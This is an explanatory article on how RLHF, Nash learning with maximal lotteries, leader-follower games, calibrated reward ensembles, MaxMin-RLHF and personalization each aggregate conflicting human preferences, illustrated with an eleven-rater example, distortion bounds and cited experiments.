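Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the theory. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favorite color and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. For the population in their blue, red and green example, where most people put blue first, the model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, the Borda winner. The model trained with the lottery-based method almost always answered blue. Both models chose blue when green was removed. When the population's preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the RLHF model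 always gave one arbitrary color, while the other model named each color about a third of the time. This is strong evidence that each training method follows the rule it should in theory. But we can infer little from it about open-ended conversation, where nobody can list the options or knows the true majorities.

Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on real prompts, using the model Qwen2.5-0.5B and a dataset of human ratings. The Nash-trained model beat the RLHF-trained one in 61 percent of comparisons. A preference model fitted to the dataset decided each comparison, which probably favored the Nash-trained model, because Nash learning trains a model to produce responses that a preference model rates as better.

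### Objections to answering by lottery

A Nash-trained model can give different answers when someone asks a contested question twice. That may be fine for choosing a poem, but Pásztor and colleagues note that it is undesirable where people need consistent answers. The randomness can also look odd. In the example with eleven raters, the model would give answer C three times as often as B, although nine of the raters prefer B to C and both Borda's and Kemeny's rules rank C last.

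Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a leader gives an answer and a follower, who has seen it, tries to give a better one. The leader no longer gains from randomizing, so it picks the answer whose worst defeat is narrowest, which for the eleven raters is A. If the user isn't satisfied, the follower offers C, then B, then A again. With three equal camps, a user therefore sees their favorite within three answers. Three draws from the lottery would include it 70 percent of the time.

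In the Qwen experiment, the leader's answers tied with those of the Nash-trained model, and the follower's revisions beat them 59 percent of the time, though this required generating a second answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower also won more comparisons than the leader on a chat benchmark. But it scored 62 percent on a test of following checkable instructions, while the leader scored 72 percent.

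Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that near-copies of a response can also distort the lottery, however close they are to the original. Exact copies are harmless because they share the original's probability. Suppose 501 of 1,000 raters prefer A to X, so the lottery always chooses A. Now add a paraphrase, A′, which beats A by 510 to 490 because its wording is slightly smoother, but loses to X by 501 to 499. The three responses form a cycle with margins of 2, 2 and 20, and X's probability rises from zero to 83 percent. The damage is limited here because the raters were almost evenly split between X and either version of A. The clone-robust weighting developed for Bradley–Terry fits was not designed for this lottery.

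Finally, training is harder. A reward model scores each response once, but a preference model has to compare it with a response from an opponent that keeps changing as it learns. Pásztor and colleagues say these changes can keep training from converging.

### How much average usefulness each method can lose

Serving people well on average is a different goal from following majorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

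In one model of how raters choose, each person values each response somewhere between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where u(x) is the value that person gives x. The number η measures how decisive raters are. If η is 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99 percent of the time, but someone who values x only 0.1 more than y picks it 62 percent of the time.

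No method can avoid some loss if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose η is 5 and there are many responses. One percent of people value response S at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 99 percent value S at 0 and everything else at about 0.004. The first group nearly always picks S, the second picks it slightly less than half the time, and overall S gets 50 percent of the votes against every other response. Votes split evenly between every pair of responses, so no method can single out S. Yet its average value is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other response.

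Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning never does worse than this unavoidable minimum, which is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

or about η/2 when raters are decisive. The proof is short. For η = 5, a person's probability of preferring x to y exceeds 1/2 by at most 1.25 × u(x) − 0.49 × u(y). The Nash policy at least draws with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives 0 ≤ 1.25 × (Nash average) − 0.49 × (best average), so the best average is at most about 2.5 times the Nash average.

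Reward learning has a weaker guarantee because a Borda winner only has to do well against the average comparison response. The proof must compare the winner with that average response and then the average response with the best one, so the same factor applies twice.

| η | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

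The true figure for reward learning is between the values in the two columns. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always above the Nash figure, and at least about η when η is large. So with very decisive raters, Nash learning can guarantee about 2/η of the best average, and reward learning at most about half that. When raters are indecisive, choosing between the two methods makes little difference.

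These figures for reward learning assume no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, reward learning's distortion can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people like response Z best, but the starting model almost never produces it, so the trained model will in practice produce only X or Y. Most of the comparisons involve Z. A tiny minority loves Y, and everyone else slightly prefers X to Y. The minority gives Y a few more wins against Z than X gets, so Y has the higher reward and the model produces it, even though nearly everyone prefers X.

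That example depends on comparing responses that the starting model rarely writes. Sampling the compared responses from the model itself may remove much of Nash learning's advantage, because *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that RLHF can then come close to the best average. The bounds describe worst cases rather than typical populations, and they assume a common scale on which everyone's values run from 0 to 1 with the same η.

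Gölz and colleagues point out that the same analysis applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley–Terry score to many users' votes. The top-ranked model may be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, especially if the leaderboard shows some pairs of models more often than others.

### Several rewards that match the split

All the methods so far train one policy from everyone's comparisons. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead learn a weighted set of rewards (an ensemble) and train a separate policy on each. They look for an ensemble that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that the total weight of the rewards that favor x over y matches the share of raters who prefer x. For the eleven raters, an ensemble of three rewards matches all three splits exactly if the rewards rank the options A>B>C,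 B>C>A and C>A>B and have weights of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11.

In this case no other mixture of rankings fits the pairwise splits. Usually many mixtures do, so the rewards in an ensemble don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require demographic categories or a record of who made each comparison.

A small ensemble of rewards can come close to matching how raters split. If a developer could copy the preferences of k raters drawn at random, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards would typically come within 10 percentage points of the true split. But nobody observes the raters' full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the splits alone is NP-hard, even for a single prompt. They therefore build the ensemble greedily, fitting one reward to the vote shares,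 fitting the next to the remaining errors, readjusting the weights and repeating. They also prove that a developer can remove rewards that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of accuracy.

They tested this with eight rewards based on Llama 3 8B, using four datasets with several ratings per pair. On prompts outside the training data, ensembles of two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single reward that counts each pair as a clear win for one side. The rewards also ranked new responses differently from one another.

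That benchmark is easy to beat when raters are closely divided. In one dataset, the larger side averaged 63 percent of the vote. For a 63–37 split, the best one-sided reward has a squared error of 0.137, while guessing 50 percent has an error of only 0.017. The result is more impressive on the Reddit summaries dataset, where the majority averaged 84 percent and guessing 50 percent would usually do worse than the one-sided reward. A standard Bradley–Terry reward would have been a more demanding comparison, because it predicts vote shares as well as winners.

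Having an ensemble postpones the decision about conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use one:

- The system shows the user answers from all the policies, or merges them into one statement. Someone has to decide how to merge them, and which views are too extreme to include.
- The user chooses a policy, or the system picks one that fits the user's stated preferences.
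- The system draws a policy at random according to the weights. This amounts to letting a randomly chosen rater decide each answer.

They add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views on highly contested questions, although a seemingly neutral answer can also be biased.

It takes fewer resources to keep one model and instruct it to take a particular viewpoint, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models given such instructions are often inconsistent or fall back on stereotypes.

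### Training for the worst-off group

Matching the population's split still leaves much smaller groups with little influence. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Chakraborty and others that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore a minority. As a remedy, Chakraborty's team proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each group and then trains one policy to maximize the average reward of the group where it is lowest.

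Suppose each of the three camps among the eleven raters values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0. The policy that makes the worst-off camp as well off as possible gives A, B and C equally often. Each camp then gets an average of 1, and the camp of two has as much influence as the camp of five.

The result depends on who counts as a group. If the developer puts the B>C>A and C>A>B raters into one group of six and averages their values, the best policy gives B 83 percent of the time, A 17 percent and C never. The two C>A>B raters now usually get their last choice, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The method also has to compare rewards between groups, which requires a common starting point that raters' comparisons alone don't provide. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that developers usually form groups from demographics or from patterns in people's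 choices. Grouping by demographics misses disagreement between people with the same background, and narrow groups may provide too little data to learn from.

The table shows how often a model would give each answer to the eleven raters' question under each method, if no penalty kept it near its starting point:

| Training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 0% | 100% | 0% |
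| Smoothed Kemeny reward, fully minimized | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Calibrated ensemble, one policy drawn at random | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| Worst-off of the three camps | 33% | 33% | 33% |

### A reward for each user

Personalization departs furthest from a single score by giving each user their own objective. No single user compares enough responses to train a whole model, so these methods assume that people's rewards resemble one another. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes systems that treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components, or as a point in a space with few dimensions, and estimate that reward from a handful of the person's choices. A small add-on then adapts the shared model to that person.

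Personalizing answers removes the conflict if each answer affects only the person who asked for it, because each of the eleven raters could receive their own first choice. However, a system that learns what people already like may narrow the information they see and reinforce their existing views. Halpern and colleagues report calls for limits on personalization for this reason, and in their ensemble paper they deliberately keep the number of rewards small.

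Those limits have to apply to everyone, so people who disagree about them still need a common rule. They also need one for requests that could harm others, and for how the model treats a new user whose preferences it doesn't yet know. Even the shared components come from pooled comparisons, so a person whose tastes are unlike anyone else's in the data gets the closest available mixture of other people's tastes.
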